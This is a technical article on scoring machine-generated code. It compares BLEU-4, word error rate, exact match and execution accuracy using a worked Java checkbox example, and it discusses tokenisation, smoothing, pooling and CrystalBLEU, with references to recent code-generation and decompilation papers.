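# Word error rate and BLEU-4 as measures of generated code

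## What it means to score generated code

In code generation, a machine-learning model writes program source code. The input may be a description in English, a half-written file, a program in another language, or the compiled form of a program whose source code is missing. Researchers usually want a single score for each model so they can compare models. When a correct version of the code already exists, they can get this score either by comparing the model's text with the correct text or by running the model's code and checking the result.

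The correct version of the code is called the reference, and the model's output is called the candidate. The best-known measures for comparing them were designed for human language, BLEU-4 for machine translation and word error rate for speech recognition. Li, Wu and Qian (2019) argued in *Adabot*, a paper on recovering Java source code from compiled Java, that word error rate suits code better than BLEU-4 does. Whether they were right depends partly on what the score is meant to measure.

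### A small example

Li and colleagues illustrated their argument with a short Java program that creates a checkbox and looks up its height. Without its outer wrapping and the long package name, the program comes down to two statements:

```java
JCheckBox obj = new JCheckBox ( ) ;
obj . getHeight ( ) ;
```

The first statement creates a checkbox and names it `obj`. The second calls its `getHeight` method, which returns the checkbox's height in pixels. Suppose these two statements are the reference, and three models each produce a different candidate.

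| Candidate | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | `JCheckBox obj = new JCheckBox ( ) ; obj . getGraphics ( ) ;` | Compiles, but calls the wrong method |
| B | `obj . getHeight ( ) ; JCheckBox obj = new JCheckBox ( ) ;` | Does not compile |
| C | `JCheckBox box = new JCheckBox ( ) ; box . getHeight ( ) ;` | Correct |

In the original figure, the faulty output calls `getGrapics`, a misspelling that matches no method, so a compiler would reject it. Candidate A calls the real method `getGraphics`, which returns an object for drawing on the checkbox. This error is worse because the compiler accepts it. Candidate B uses `obj` before the statement that declares it, which Java does not allow. Candidate C behaves exactly as the reference does, because a local variable's name doesn't affect what a program does.

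### Tokens, structure and lexicon

Text measures count units of code, usually tokens. Oracle's *Java Language Specification Third Edition* lists five kinds of token: identifiers (names), keywords, literals (values written out in the code, such as `42`), separators and operators. White space and comments are not tokens. By these rules, the reference has 14 tokens: five identifiers, the keyword `new`, the operator `=`, and seven separators.

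The structure of code is the arrangement of its keywords, brackets and statements, and its lexicon is the choice of identifiers and literal values. Candidates A and C have the same structure as the reference and differ from it only in lexicon. Candidate B has all the words of the reference, but in the wrong order.

Code can also be split into tokens at every space, which is simpler than following Java's own rules. Programmers normally write `obj.getHeight();` without spaces, so this method turns the whole second statement into a single token. Language models use a third method. Their tokenizers, the programs that split text before a model reads it, build a vocabulary of subwords from the most frequent character sequences. As *TokDrift* (2025) points out, frequency does not follow grammar, so the cuts often fall in places that make no sense to a programmer. *Are you going to finish that?*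 (2026) measured how often this happens, using 200 snippets in each of six programming languages. The end of a punctuation mark fell inside a longer token at least half the time for every tokenizer tested except that of Google's Gemma models, where the rate was about 17%. Li and colleagues found that subword splitting also broke up names such as `KeyEvent` in their data by leaving the capital K as a separate token.

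The same error can affect the score more or less, depending on how the code is split. Writing `getGraphics` instead of `getHeight` makes one unit of 14 wrong under Java's rules, but one of six if normally spaced code is split at the spaces. A subword tokenizer might separate `get` from `Height`, and then half of the name still counts as right. Two papers' scores are therefore comparable only if both split the code in the same way. Machine translation researchers ran into this problem earlier, and *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) mentions SacreBLEU, a version of BLEU meant to standardize the splitting.

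### How far the task fixes the answer

*Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (KC and Morrison, 2023) sorts the field by the model's input: a description in natural language, compiled code, partial source code, or source code in another language. These tasks leave the model different amounts of freedom, so scoring its output against a single reference is fairer for some tasks than for others.

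A description leaves the most freedom. Ten programmers who read the same request will write ten different programs, several of them correct. KC and Morrison discuss a problem this causes in training, called program aliasing. Many programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, but training against one of them penalizes all the others. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, handle the problem in different ways. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) reports that evaluations on CONCODE rely on reference solutions, while those on HumanEval rely on tests, an average of 7.7 per task. APPS and DS-1000 allow both.

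Translation between programming languages is more constrained, because the original program determines what the new one must do, though not how it is written. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) considered only benchmarks with tests, because one function can be written in many ways and comparing a translation with just one of them is not enough.

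Decompilation is the recovery of readable source code from compiled code, which does not contain the whole original. In *SoK*, a survey of decompilation with language models, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe compilation as many-to-one, meaning that different source texts can yield the same compiled program. A decompiler therefore cannot be certain of recovering the text that the programmer wrote. Li and colleagues, however, took the task to have only one right answer because the programmer wrote one particular original.

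Compiled Java keeps the names of classes and methods, because Java looks them up by name when the program runs. In the checkbox example, a model that writes `getGraphics` has therefore misread its input. But by default the Java compiler discards the names of local variables, so the reference and candidate C compile to the same instructions. A model that writes `box` is guessing a name that its input doesn't contain, and it may have had no way to do better.

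Completing a single line probably leaves the least freedom, because the line has to fit the code around it and use names that the project already contains. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that calls `processData` where the developer needed `processPurchase`, a method defined in another file. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CARET*, accept a match with a single reference line as a reasonable stand-in for correctness, arguing that one statement has far fewer equivalent forms than the body of a function. For whole functions, they consider execution the appropriate check. *CoRoVA* (2025) likewise restricts its evaluation to single lines, because comparison with a reference becomes more ambiguous as the completion grows.

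### Four measures

BLEU-4 reflects how many of the candidate's n-grams (here, runs of one to four consecutive tokens) also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. It ranges from 0 to 100. Word error rate is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the candidate into the reference, divided by the number of tokens in the reference, so lower is better. Exact match is the share of candidates identical to their references. Execution accuracy is the share of candidates that give the right result when run, which in practice means passing a set of tests.

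Edit similarity is closely related to word error rate. It is calculated by dividing the edit distance (the same smallest number of edits, but usually counted in characters) by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from one, so higher is better. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) describes exact match and edit similarity as widely adopted in research on completion.

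Word error rate has not been widely adopted in decompilation, the field in which Li and colleagues made their case. Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different metrics in 22 recent papers, and word error rate is not among them. Three of the papers report edit similarity, one reports BLEU-4, and 16 run the recovered code in some way. The decompilation papers *VulDec* (2026) and *CoDe-R* (2026) still report BLEU-4, the second as a supplement to the share of programs that compile and work.

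### One snippet or a whole test set

The number in a results table nearly always covers a whole test set, and some metrics allow more than one way to calculate it from individual snippets. Exact match and execution accuracy mark each snippet right or wrong, so the total is the share that are right. Word error rate can be averaged across snippets, or calculated by dividing the total number of errors by the total number of tokens. Suppose a test set has two snippets, one with 10 tokens and five errors, the other with 90 tokens and no errors. The average of 50% and 0% is 25%, but five errors in 100 tokens is 5%. BLEU-4 can also be calculated in either of these ways, by averaging or by pooling counts.

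Tests raise the same issue. Paul and colleagues distinguish the share of tasks on which a model's code passes every test from the average share of tests it passes per task. A model whose code passes nine out of ten tests on every task would score 0% on the first measure and 90% on the second.

A test-set score also doesn't show how the errors are spread, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to use the code. If 100 snippets of 14 tokens each contain 14 wrong tokens in total, the word error rate is 1%. Those errors could all be in one snippet, with the other 99 perfect, or there could be one wrong method name in each of 14 snippets, which would make 14 of the 100 programs faulty.

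### Closeness, repair and behaviour

A score for generated code may represent how close the code is to the reference, how much effort it would take to repair, or whether it behaves correctly. Papers often shift between these meanings, which seems to cause much of the disagreement about metrics.

Similarity to the reference code is sometimes a goal in itself. People often decompile a program to understand it, and code that resembles what a programmer wrote is easier to read than code that merely works. For this reason, *Decaf* (2026), a paper on a decompilation system, reports edit distance from the original source alongside functional correctness. Similarity can also serve as a training signal. Dai and colleagues reward their model in proportion to how similar its line is to the true line, because exact matches alone would be too rare for the model to learn from.

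A developer who takes a model's suggestion and then fixes it cares about repair effort. Edit distance is an imperfect measure of that effort because typing is a small part of the work. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes edit distance as the effort needed to turn the output into the reference. Candidate A needs only one changed name, but the error is hard to notice because the compiler gives no warning. Candidate B needs several tokens moved, but the compiler would point straight to the fault, and one cut-and-paste would fix it. A person repairing code also stops at the nearest program that works, which may not be the reference. Candidate C needs no repair at all, yet its edit distance from the reference is not zero.

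There is some evidence that repair effort is hard to measure with any current metric. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) treats estimating this effort as a separate task from checking whether the code works. None of the metrics tested scored above 10% on a correlation scale where 0% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect prediction.

If the code is going to run, its behaviour matters most. Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond BLEU* that text similarity can mislead about behaviour, because equivalent programs may look different, as candidate C does, and programs that look alike may behave differently, as with candidate A. Code that compiles may also behave incorrectly. In *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries*, a study of programs in Google's language Dart, Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal (2026)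 found that only 21.0% to 23.3% of the candidates that compiled also passed the tests. Tests can miss errors too. The checkbox program does nothing with the height it looks up, so a test that examined only the program's output would miss the error in candidate A. To catch it, the test would have to record which method the program called.

Which system ranks first can depend on whether generated code is scored by its closeness to a reference or by its behaviour. Kohli and colleagues ran eight decompilation methods on 45,000 test samples. SK2Decompile had the highest edit similarity, 0.42, but only 33% of its outputs ran correctly. Agent4Decompile had the highest share of outputs that ran correctly, 58%, but its edit similarity was only 0.25. Their designs probably explain much of the gap. Agent4Decompile repeatedly repairs its output using feedback from compiling and running it, whereas SK2Decompile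 uses a separate model to choose good names.

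## How BLEU-4 scores code

*TensorBLEU* (2025) recounts that Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation of machine translation was slow and expensive. They reasoned that a good translation should share many words and phrases with one written by a person.

Software engineering researchers applied BLEU to code with little adaptation. *CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) reports that they adopted it because it is easy to compute for any programming language and makes automatic evaluation possible at scale. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) lists the metrics used in 13 works on code generation from 2016 to 2022, and ten of those works used BLEU. It notes that translation researchers had checked BLEU against human judgement, but nobody had done the same for code generation. BLEU-4 is least stable on short snippets. *Evaluation*, a set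 of lecture slides (Fried, 2024), reports that most snippets before 2020 were short and that researchers scored them with BLEU or exact match.

### The formula

For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU-4 combines the four precisions with a factor for length, the brevity penalty (BP):

```text
BLEU-4 = 100 × BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

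BP = 1               if c ≥ r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)     if c < r
```

Here c is the number of tokens in the candidate and r is the number in the reference. Some papers leave out the factor of 100 and report scores from 0 to 1.

The precisions are "clipped", which means that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Suppose a model reproduces the checkbox program perfectly and then writes `obj . getHeight ( ) ;` a second time. Every n-gram in its output occurs somewhere in the reference, so without clipping it would score 100, and so would a model that got stuck and repeated the line forever. With clipping, the six extra tokens earn nothing. The precisions are 14/20, 13/19, 12/18 and 11/17, and the score is 67.4. (The second call is harmless, as it happens, and the program still works.)

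The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Halving any one of them lowers the score by about 16%. If any of them is zero, the score is zero.

BLEU-4 includes a brevity penalty because precision doesn't account for tokens missing from the candidate. If a model wrote only the first statement of the checkbox program, its eight tokens would all be correct and all four precisions would be perfect. The penalty of e^(1 − 14/8), or 0.47, lowers the score from 100 to 47.2. Output that is too long needs no separate penalty because the extra tokens already lower the precisions.

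Published descriptions of the formula don't always agree. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019), a study of Java-to-C# translation, and *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) both give the brevity penalty as the candidate's length divided by the reference's. Under that rule the half-finished program would score 57.1 instead of 47.2. The appendix to *Out of the BLEU* divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference instead of the candidate, which would give the program with the repeated line a perfect score. This is probably an error only in the written formula, because the study computed its scores with the standard SacreBLEU package.

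### The three candidates, step by step

The reference has 14 tokens, so it has 13 runs of two tokens, 12 of three and 11 of four. All three candidates also have 14 tokens, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the score depends only on the precisions.

| | A (wrong method) | B (statements swapped) | C (variable renamed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-grams | 13/14 | 14/14 | 12/14 |
| 2-grams | 11/13 | 12/13 | 9/13 |
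| 3-grams | 9/12 | 10/12 | 7/12 |
| 4-grams | 7/11 | 8/11 | 5/11 |
| **BLEU-4** | **78.3** | **86.5** | **63.0** |

In candidate A, the eleventh token is `getGraphics`. Because of it, one 1-gram, two 2-grams (`. getGraphics` and `getGraphics (`), three 3-grams and four 4-grams don't match the reference. The product of the four n-gram precisions is 0.375, and its fourth root is 0.783.

Candidate B has all the right tokens. Swapping the statements creates one new join, where `JCheckBox` follows the semicolon after `getHeight ( )`. Only the n-grams that cross this join don't match the reference: one 2-gram, two 3-grams and three 4-grams.

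Candidate C has `box` in two places where the reference has `obj`. The first is near the start of the program, so fewer n-grams contain it, but together the two substitutions still keep six of the 11 4-grams from matching.

So the program that doesn't compile gets the highest score, and the only correct one gets the lowest. This problem isn't limited to tiny examples. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) shows it with a longer Java method. The reference searches a list and returns the position of an item. One candidate keeps the same loop but returns only true or false, depending on whether the item is there. Another returns the right position but steps through the list with a counter. BLEU is higher for the first candidate, even though only the second is correct.

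### Where an error falls

A wrong token in the middle of a program makes ten n-grams wrong, while one at either end affects only four, one of each length. If a model wrote `JButton` for the first `JCheckBox` in the example and got everything else right, it would score 91.9. The program wouldn't compile, because a `JCheckBox` is not a `JButton`. Candidate A also has one wrong token but scores almost 14 points less.

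Adjacent errors lower the score less than scattered ones. Two adjacent wrong tokens in mid-program keep five 4-grams from matching, while two that are far apart keep eight from matching. This lowers the score for renamed variables, whose uses tend to be scattered. If the model uses a different name for a local variable that occurs ten times in a 100-token function, up to 40 of the 97 4-grams can fail to match, although the function behaves the same.

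BLEU-4 doesn't measure how close a wrong token is to the right one. If candidate A used the misspelled `getGrapics` from Li and colleagues' original figure instead of `getGraphics`, it would still score 78.3, as it would with any other name that doesn't occur in the reference.

BLEU-4 penalizes moving whole blocks of code only slightly. Swapping the two halves of a program creates one new join however long the halves are, so the penalty shrinks as the program grows. For a program of 100 tokens in which no n-gram repeats, exchanging the first 50 tokens with the last 50 gives a BLEU-4 of 98.5. A small penalty is reasonable for prose, where two sentences can often change places without much harm, but statements in code usually depend on the ones before them. Some parts of a program, such as the methods of a Java class, can stand in any order, and a small penalty is appropriate for those.

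### Short snippets and smoothing

The second statement of the example can also be scored by itself, as a test item of six tokens. The reference is `obj . getHeight ( ) ;` and the candidate is `obj . getGraphics ( ) ;`. The precisions are 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0/3. All three 4-grams contain the wrong name, so the product is zero and the score is zero, whereas candidate A scored 78.3 with the same error.

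Smoothing is the general name for adjustments that avoid such zeros. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared a number of them for translation. The choice has a large effect on a single line of code:

| Treatment of the missing 4-grams | BLEU-4 for the one-line candidate |
|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 |
| Count half a match (SacreBLEU's default) | 38.0 |
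| Add one to both parts of each fraction, from 2-grams up | 48.5 |
| Leave 4-grams out and average the other three | 50.0 |

Snippets of fewer than four tokens have no 4-grams. For example, `return x ;` has three tokens, so its 4-gram precision is 0/0 even for a perfect copy. Software that treats this as zero gives the copy a score of 0, while software that adds one to the numerator and denominator gets 1/1 and gives the copy 100. The average score on a dataset with many very short snippets can therefore vary widely depending on how the software handles this case, which papers often don't mention.

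Bugs in NLTK, a popular Python toolkit for language processing, have added to the confusion. Some older releases skipped n-gram lengths that had no matches, even when the user had asked for no smoothing. A later release had a faulty smoothing formula that could produce precisions above 100% for very short output. The NLTK developers have since fixed both bugs.

### Scoring a whole test set

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, not single sentences. The standard calculation adds up the matches and the n-grams over all snippets, computes four precisions from the totals, and then takes their geometric mean. Post (2018) notes in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that zero counts are rare in these totals, because a test set nearly always contains at least one matching 4-gram.

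As with word error rate, pooling can give a very different result from averaging the snippet scores. For example, a test set might contain the full checkbox program, which the model reproduces perfectly, and the one-line statement with the wrong method name. Without smoothing, the snippet scores are 100 and 0, which average to 50. Pooling the counts gives precisions of 19/20, 16/18, 13/16 and 11/14, and a BLEU-4 of 85.7.

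Both figures are correct. Averaging gives each snippet the same weight, while pooling gives long snippets more. Pooling also compares total lengths for the brevity penalty, so a model that cuts one snippet short and pads another may avoid the penalty entirely. A paper that reports "BLEU" needs to say which calculation it used, because the choice changes the score by more than 35 points in this example.

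### N-grams that any two programs share

A Java program that creates a random number generator and asks it for a number has nothing to do with checkboxes:

```java
Random obj = new Random ( ) ;
obj . nextInt ( ) ;
```

It gets a BLEU-4 of 43.7 when scored against the checkbox program. Most of the overlap comes from brackets, semicolons, `= new` and the name `obj`. Eghbali and Pradel call these "trivially shared" n-grams. Programming languages are verbose and programmers follow conventions, so unrelated pieces of code have many n-grams in common. This makes it harder to distinguish truly similar code from code that is merely in the same language.

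As a remedy, *CrystalBLEU* proposes a modified measure of the same name. Its published software counts all runs of one to four tokens (n-grams) in a large body of code and ignores the 500 most frequent when it calculates the score. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) gives the formula, which is the BLEU formula with those n-grams removed from both the matches and the totals.

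To see the effect on the example, suppose the list contains the single tokens `=`, `new`, `(`, `)`, `;` and `.`, and the runs `= new`, `( )`, `) ;` and `( ) ;`, all of which are very common in Java.

| Candidate | BLEU-4 | With the common n-grams removed |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong method) | 78.3 | 71.9 |
| B (does not compile) | 86.5 | 84.5 |
| C (correct) | 63.0 | 51.1 |
| Random number program | 43.7 | 30.1 |

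The unrelated program's score drops the most, as intended. But the three original candidates stay in the same order, with the broken program scoring highest and the correct one lowest. Removing common n-grams reduces the credit for trivial matches but does not correct for renamed variables or swapped statements. In the list-searching example from Zhou and colleagues, the wrong method also gets a higher CrystalBLEU score.

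To test CrystalBLEU, Eghbali and Pradel used pairs of programs that do the same thing and pairs that don't. They divided the average similarity of the first group by that of the second and called the ratio "distinguishability". On two existing datasets and a new one of equivalent programs, CrystalBLEU separated similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times more effectively than BLEU and an earlier variant of BLEU for code. One of the existing datasets, BigCloneBench, is unreliable for this test because many of the pairs it labels equivalent do different things. The new dataset is better because it comes from the programming contest site ShareCode, where solutions to the same problem have all passed the same tests.

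Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on the ShareCode data, which has 6,958 snippets for 278 problems in Java and C++. In Java, BLEU had a distinguishability of 2.36 and CrystalBLEU 5.96. Their own measure, CodeBERTScore, which compares a language model's numerical representations of tokens, reached 9.56. They then showed that the ratio means little, because raising every CodeBERTScore to a high power increased its distinguishability to 120,000 without changing how it ranked any set of candidates. For example, if similar pairs average 0.9 and dissimilar pairs 0.3, the ratio is 3, and squaring those two numbers makes it 9. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a fair comparison of metrics has to use how they rank examples, not the size of their scores.

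This objection seems right, but it applies equally to their own best result and to CrystalBLEU's, and it doesn't show that CrystalBLEU is worse than BLEU. Another of their experiments gives some evidence that it is. They checked how well each metric's ranking of candidates agreed with test results, and CrystalBLEU did slightly worse than BLEU in Java and Python, and clearly worse in C++ and JavaScript.

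Papers that use CrystalBLEU also need to report how many n-grams the metric ignores. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of models that write driving scenarios for a simulator, ignores 500 and cites a recommended range of 100 to 1,000, which Eghbali and Pradel worked out for Java and C++. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* ignores only 50. Scores from the two papers would not be comparable even if both had counted n-grams in the same body of code.

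### Tokenisation and software

All the scores for the checkbox example so far follow Java's own rules for tokens. With normally spaced code split only at the spaces, the reference shrinks to six tokens, and the scores without smoothing become:

| Candidate | Java's tokens | Split at spaces |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong method) | 78.3 | 76.0 |
| B (does not compile) | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| C (correct) | 63.0 | 0 |

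Candidates A and B lose a few points. Candidate C scores zero because the new variable name changes two of the six tokens, so no run of four tokens matches the reference.

Differences in translation research are smaller. Post scored one translation system's output after preparing the text in several common ways. The same German-to-English output scored between 31.2 and 33.0, a gap of 1.8 points, which is larger than the improvement many papers report. He traced most of the variation to how researchers had tokenised and normalised the reference.

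One of Post's hypothetical cases is especially relevant to code, which is full of rare names. Older models had a limited vocabulary, and researchers replaced rare words with a placeholder for "unknown". If they also replaced rare words in the reference, two different rare words would count as a match. In Post's test, this raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. If `getHeight` and `getGraphics` both became the placeholder, candidate A would score 100.

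Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that does its own tokenising, so that users don't process the reference themselves, and prints a line recording the settings. *TensorBLEU* describes it as the gold standard for published scores. Its default tokeniser, however, follows the rules of a translation conference, which can go wrong on text that isn't ordinary prose. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example using glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as `GERN1*`. One gloss sequence scored 25.61 with the default tokeniser and 10.18 with no further splitting. The tokeniser had split the asterisks from the labels, and three of the seven matching tokens were asterisks. Brackets and semicolons can inflate a score for code in the same way, although, unlike the asterisks, they really are separate tokens. For code it is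 probably best to tokenise both texts by the rules of the programming language, tell SacreBLEU not to split them further, and say so in the paper.

### Who still reports BLEU on code

BLEU is still used for tasks where a reference exists, including decompilation (*VulDec*, *CoDe-R*), though increasingly alongside other measures. In translation between programming languages, *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) relies mainly on passing tests and adds only CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares syntax trees and data flow. For driving scenarios, *David vs. Goliath* reports CrystalBLEU and the share of scripts that compile, but warns that the compilation rate can mislead because a script containing only comments would count as syntactically correct.

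*Boosting Automatic Java-to-Cangjie Translation with Multi-Stage LLM Training and Error Repair* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports BLEU together with the share of translations that behave like the original program on a set of tests. Cangjie is a new language for Huawei's HarmonyOS, with little existing code for models to learn from. The two measures mostly rose together as the system improved. Between a version trained only on pairs of Java and Cangjie programs and the complete system, BLEU rose from 68.37 to 73.79, while the share of translations that worked rose from 36.97% to 63.64%. However, a version that skipped the initial training on Cangjie's documentation had the lowest BLEU score, 67.05, but 43.03% of its translations worked, more than for the version trained only on program pairs.

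These figures compare whole systems on one test set, and the evidence for single programs is less favourable to BLEU. Näumann and colleagues generated 1,024 random C programs, compiled them, and had a model from Meta translate the machine code back into a higher-level form. They compiled the model's output and compared the resulting assembly code (machine instructions written as text) with the original's. For programs compiled without optimisation, BLEU-4 averaged 0.77 whether or not they ran correctly. With heavy optimisation, it averaged 0.60 for those that ran correctly and 0.57 for those that didn't. Assembly code is more repetitive than Java and has no variable names to get wrong, so these results may not apply to source code.

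## How word error rate scores code

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein was studying error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message damaged in transmission. He defined the distance between two sequences as the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The symbols can be characters, words or tokens. Speech recognition researchers chose words. Edit distance suits transcripts because they often have more or fewer words than the speaker said, and comparing them with the correct text position by position would go wrong after the first missing word.

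Translation researchers used word error rate before BLEU. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* (Lin and Och, 2004) traces edit distance for scoring translations to Su and colleagues in 1992, and word error rate to Nießen and colleagues in 2000. *A Survey of Deep Learning Models for Structural Code Understanding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists word error rate as one of several metrics for code borrowed from language processing.

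### The formula

```text
WER = (S + D + I) / N
```

S is the number of substitutions (wrong tokens), D the number of deletions (reference tokens missing from the candidate), I the number of insertions (extra tokens in the candidate), and N the number of tokens in the reference. Papers usually report the result as a percentage. The three names describe edits that turn the reference into the candidate. Correcting the candidate would swap the insertions and deletions but leave the total the same.

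The counts have to come from a set with the fewest possible edits, and there can be more than one such set. In Java, `static final` and `final static` mean the same thing. If the reference has one and the candidate the other, the difference can be counted as either two substitutions or a deletion and an insertion. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that the minimum total is fixed but can be divided into S, D and I in different ways. Two scoring programs can therefore report the same word error rate for a model but different numbers of substitutions.

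### Finding the smallest number of edits

Several researchers independently invented the standard algorithm between 1968 and 1974. It fills in a table in which d(i, j) is the smallest number of edits between the first i tokens of the reference and the first j tokens of the candidate:

```text
d(i, 0) = i
d(0, j) = j

d(i, j) = the smallest of:
    d(i−1, j) + 1         reference token i is missing
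    d(i, j−1) + 1         candidate token j is extra
    d(i−1, j−1) + cost    cost is 0 if the two tokens match, 1 if not
```

The first two lines cover the cases where one side is empty, so every token on the other side is an error. The rest covers the only three ways a comparison of two non-empty sequences can end: with a missing token, an extra token, or a pair of tokens. Each entry depends only on the entries directly above it, directly to its left, and diagonally above and to its left.

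Suppose the reference is the second line of the checkbox program, `obj . getHeight ( ) ;`, and the model writes it as an ordinary function call, `getHeight ( obj ) ;`. The reference runs down the side of the table and the candidate along the top:

| | start | `getHeight` | `(` | `obj` | `)` | `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| `obj` | **1** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
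| `.` | **2** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| `getHeight` | 3 | **2** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| `(` | 4 | 3 | **2** | **3** | 4 | 5 |
| `)` | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 4 |
| `;` | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **3** |

Where the `getHeight` row meets the `getHeight` column, the tokens match, so the entry is 2, the same as the entry diagonally above it. The other two routes to that entry would take 3 and 4 edits. The bottom right entry gives the total, which is three edits. The reference has six tokens, so the word error rate is 3/6, or 50%.

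The bold entries show the path with the fewest edits. It first moves down twice, because the model left out `obj` and the dot, and then diagonally through two matches. It then moves right once, for an extra `obj` between the brackets, and diagonally through two more matches.

The full checkbox program needs a table of 15 by 15 entries. The work grows with the product of the two lengths, so two 1,000-token functions need about a million entries, which a computer can still fill quickly.

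### The three candidates

Candidate A has one wrong token out of 14, a word error rate of 7.1%. Candidate C has two wrong tokens because the renamed variable occurs twice, so its word error rate is 14.3%.

Candidate B has its two statements swapped. Moving the six-token statement back would take 12 edits, six deletions and six insertions. Overwriting each statement with the other takes fewer. The declaration `JCheckBox obj = new JCheckBox ( ) ;` becomes the call `obj . getHeight ( ) ;` in four edits, by deleting `JCheckBox` twice and replacing `=` with `.` and `new` with `getHeight`. Turning the call into the declaration takes another four. The total is eight edits, so the word error rate is 57.1%.

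| Candidate | BLEU-4 (higher is better) | WER (lower is better) | Exact match | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong method) | 78.3 | 7.1% | No | No, calls the wrong method |
| B (statements swapped) | 86.5 | 57.1% | No | No, does not compile |
| C (variable renamed) | 63.0 | 14.3% | No | Yes |

B ranks first under BLEU-4 and last by a wide margin under word error rate. Edit distance matches the two programs in order from start to finish, so most tokens that have moved can't be paired, while BLEU-4 loses only the n-grams that span the new join. A wrong name has the opposite effect because it adds only one edit but stops up to ten n-grams from matching.

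Both measures rank the correct program, C, below A, which calls the wrong method, because C differs from the reference in more places. Word error rate does limit the penalty for renaming. If a model's only change is to rename a variable that occurs ten times in a 100-token function, the word error rate is 10%, wherever the variable appears.

A single substitution gives the same word error rate wherever it occurs in the code. Replacing the first `JCheckBox` with `JButton` gives a word error rate of 7.1%, the same as candidate A's, although the two BLEU-4 scores differ by almost 14 points.

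The unrelated random number program from the previous section differs from the reference in only three tokens (`Random` twice and `nextInt` once). Its word error rate is 21.4%, far better than candidate B's, although B contains exactly the right statements. BLEU-4 gives a more sensible result, with 43.7 for the random number program and 86.5 for B.

### Scores above 100%

Word error rate can exceed 100%, because N counts only the tokens in the reference and a candidate can have any number of extra ones. If a model reproduces the checkbox program and then repeats its last line three more times, the 18 extra tokens give a word error rate of 128.6%. An empty file gets a better score, 100%, even though the repetitive program works and contains everything it should.

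Some speech researchers report word accuracy, which is one minus the word error rate. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) notes that word accuracy is negative when insertions outnumber correct words. The repetitive program has 14 correct tokens and 18 insertions, so its word accuracy is −28.6%.

A single overlong output can distort the word error rate for a whole test set. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 snippets exactly right, each 14 tokens long, and on the last one writes 1,000 extra tokens before reaching its output limit. The word error rate for the set is 71%. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), a study of speech from people whose condition affects their articulation, describes models getting stuck and repeating "no" hundreds of times. The size of the error then depends on the model's output limit rather than on the quality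 of its transcription, so the study caps the score of each recording. With a cap of 100% per snippet, the word error rate in the example would be 1%.

Morris, Maier and Green (2004), in *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*, proposed match error rate, which divides the errors by the errors plus the correct matches, so it can't exceed 100%. The repetitive program would score 18/32, or 56.3%, and the empty file 100%. They considered word error rate suitable for dictation, where it reflects the work needed to restore the original words, but thought most other applications needed a measure of how much information was communicated.

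Dividing by the length of the reference also makes word error rate asymmetric. A model that writes only the first statement of the checkbox program leaves out six of 14 tokens and scores 42.9%. If that statement were the reference and the model wrote the whole program, the same six tokens would be insertions, and the score would be 6/8, or 75%. The reference is usually obvious when scoring a model, but the asymmetry matters when comparing two models' outputs with each other.

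For a given reference, though, word error rate penalizes missing and extra tokens equally. An output that stops after the first statement and one that repeats the second statement both score 42.9%. Their BLEU-4 scores are 47.2 and 67.4.

### Every token costs the same

*Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) observes that word error rate treats all errors as equally important. Replacing a word with "Patricia", which belongs to the same grammatical category, raises the error rate as much as replacing it with "playing", which doesn't. The paper describes this equal weighting as a limitation but also as the measure's main advantage, because it makes the measure simple to apply.

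Word error rate counts every token error equally, which gives punctuation a lot of weight in code. Seven of the 14 tokens in the checkbox program are brackets, semicolons and a dot. A missing semicolon counts as much as a call to the wrong method. A model that gets all five identifiers wrong and everything else right scores 35.7%, which is better than candidate B. Giving identifiers more weight would change this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

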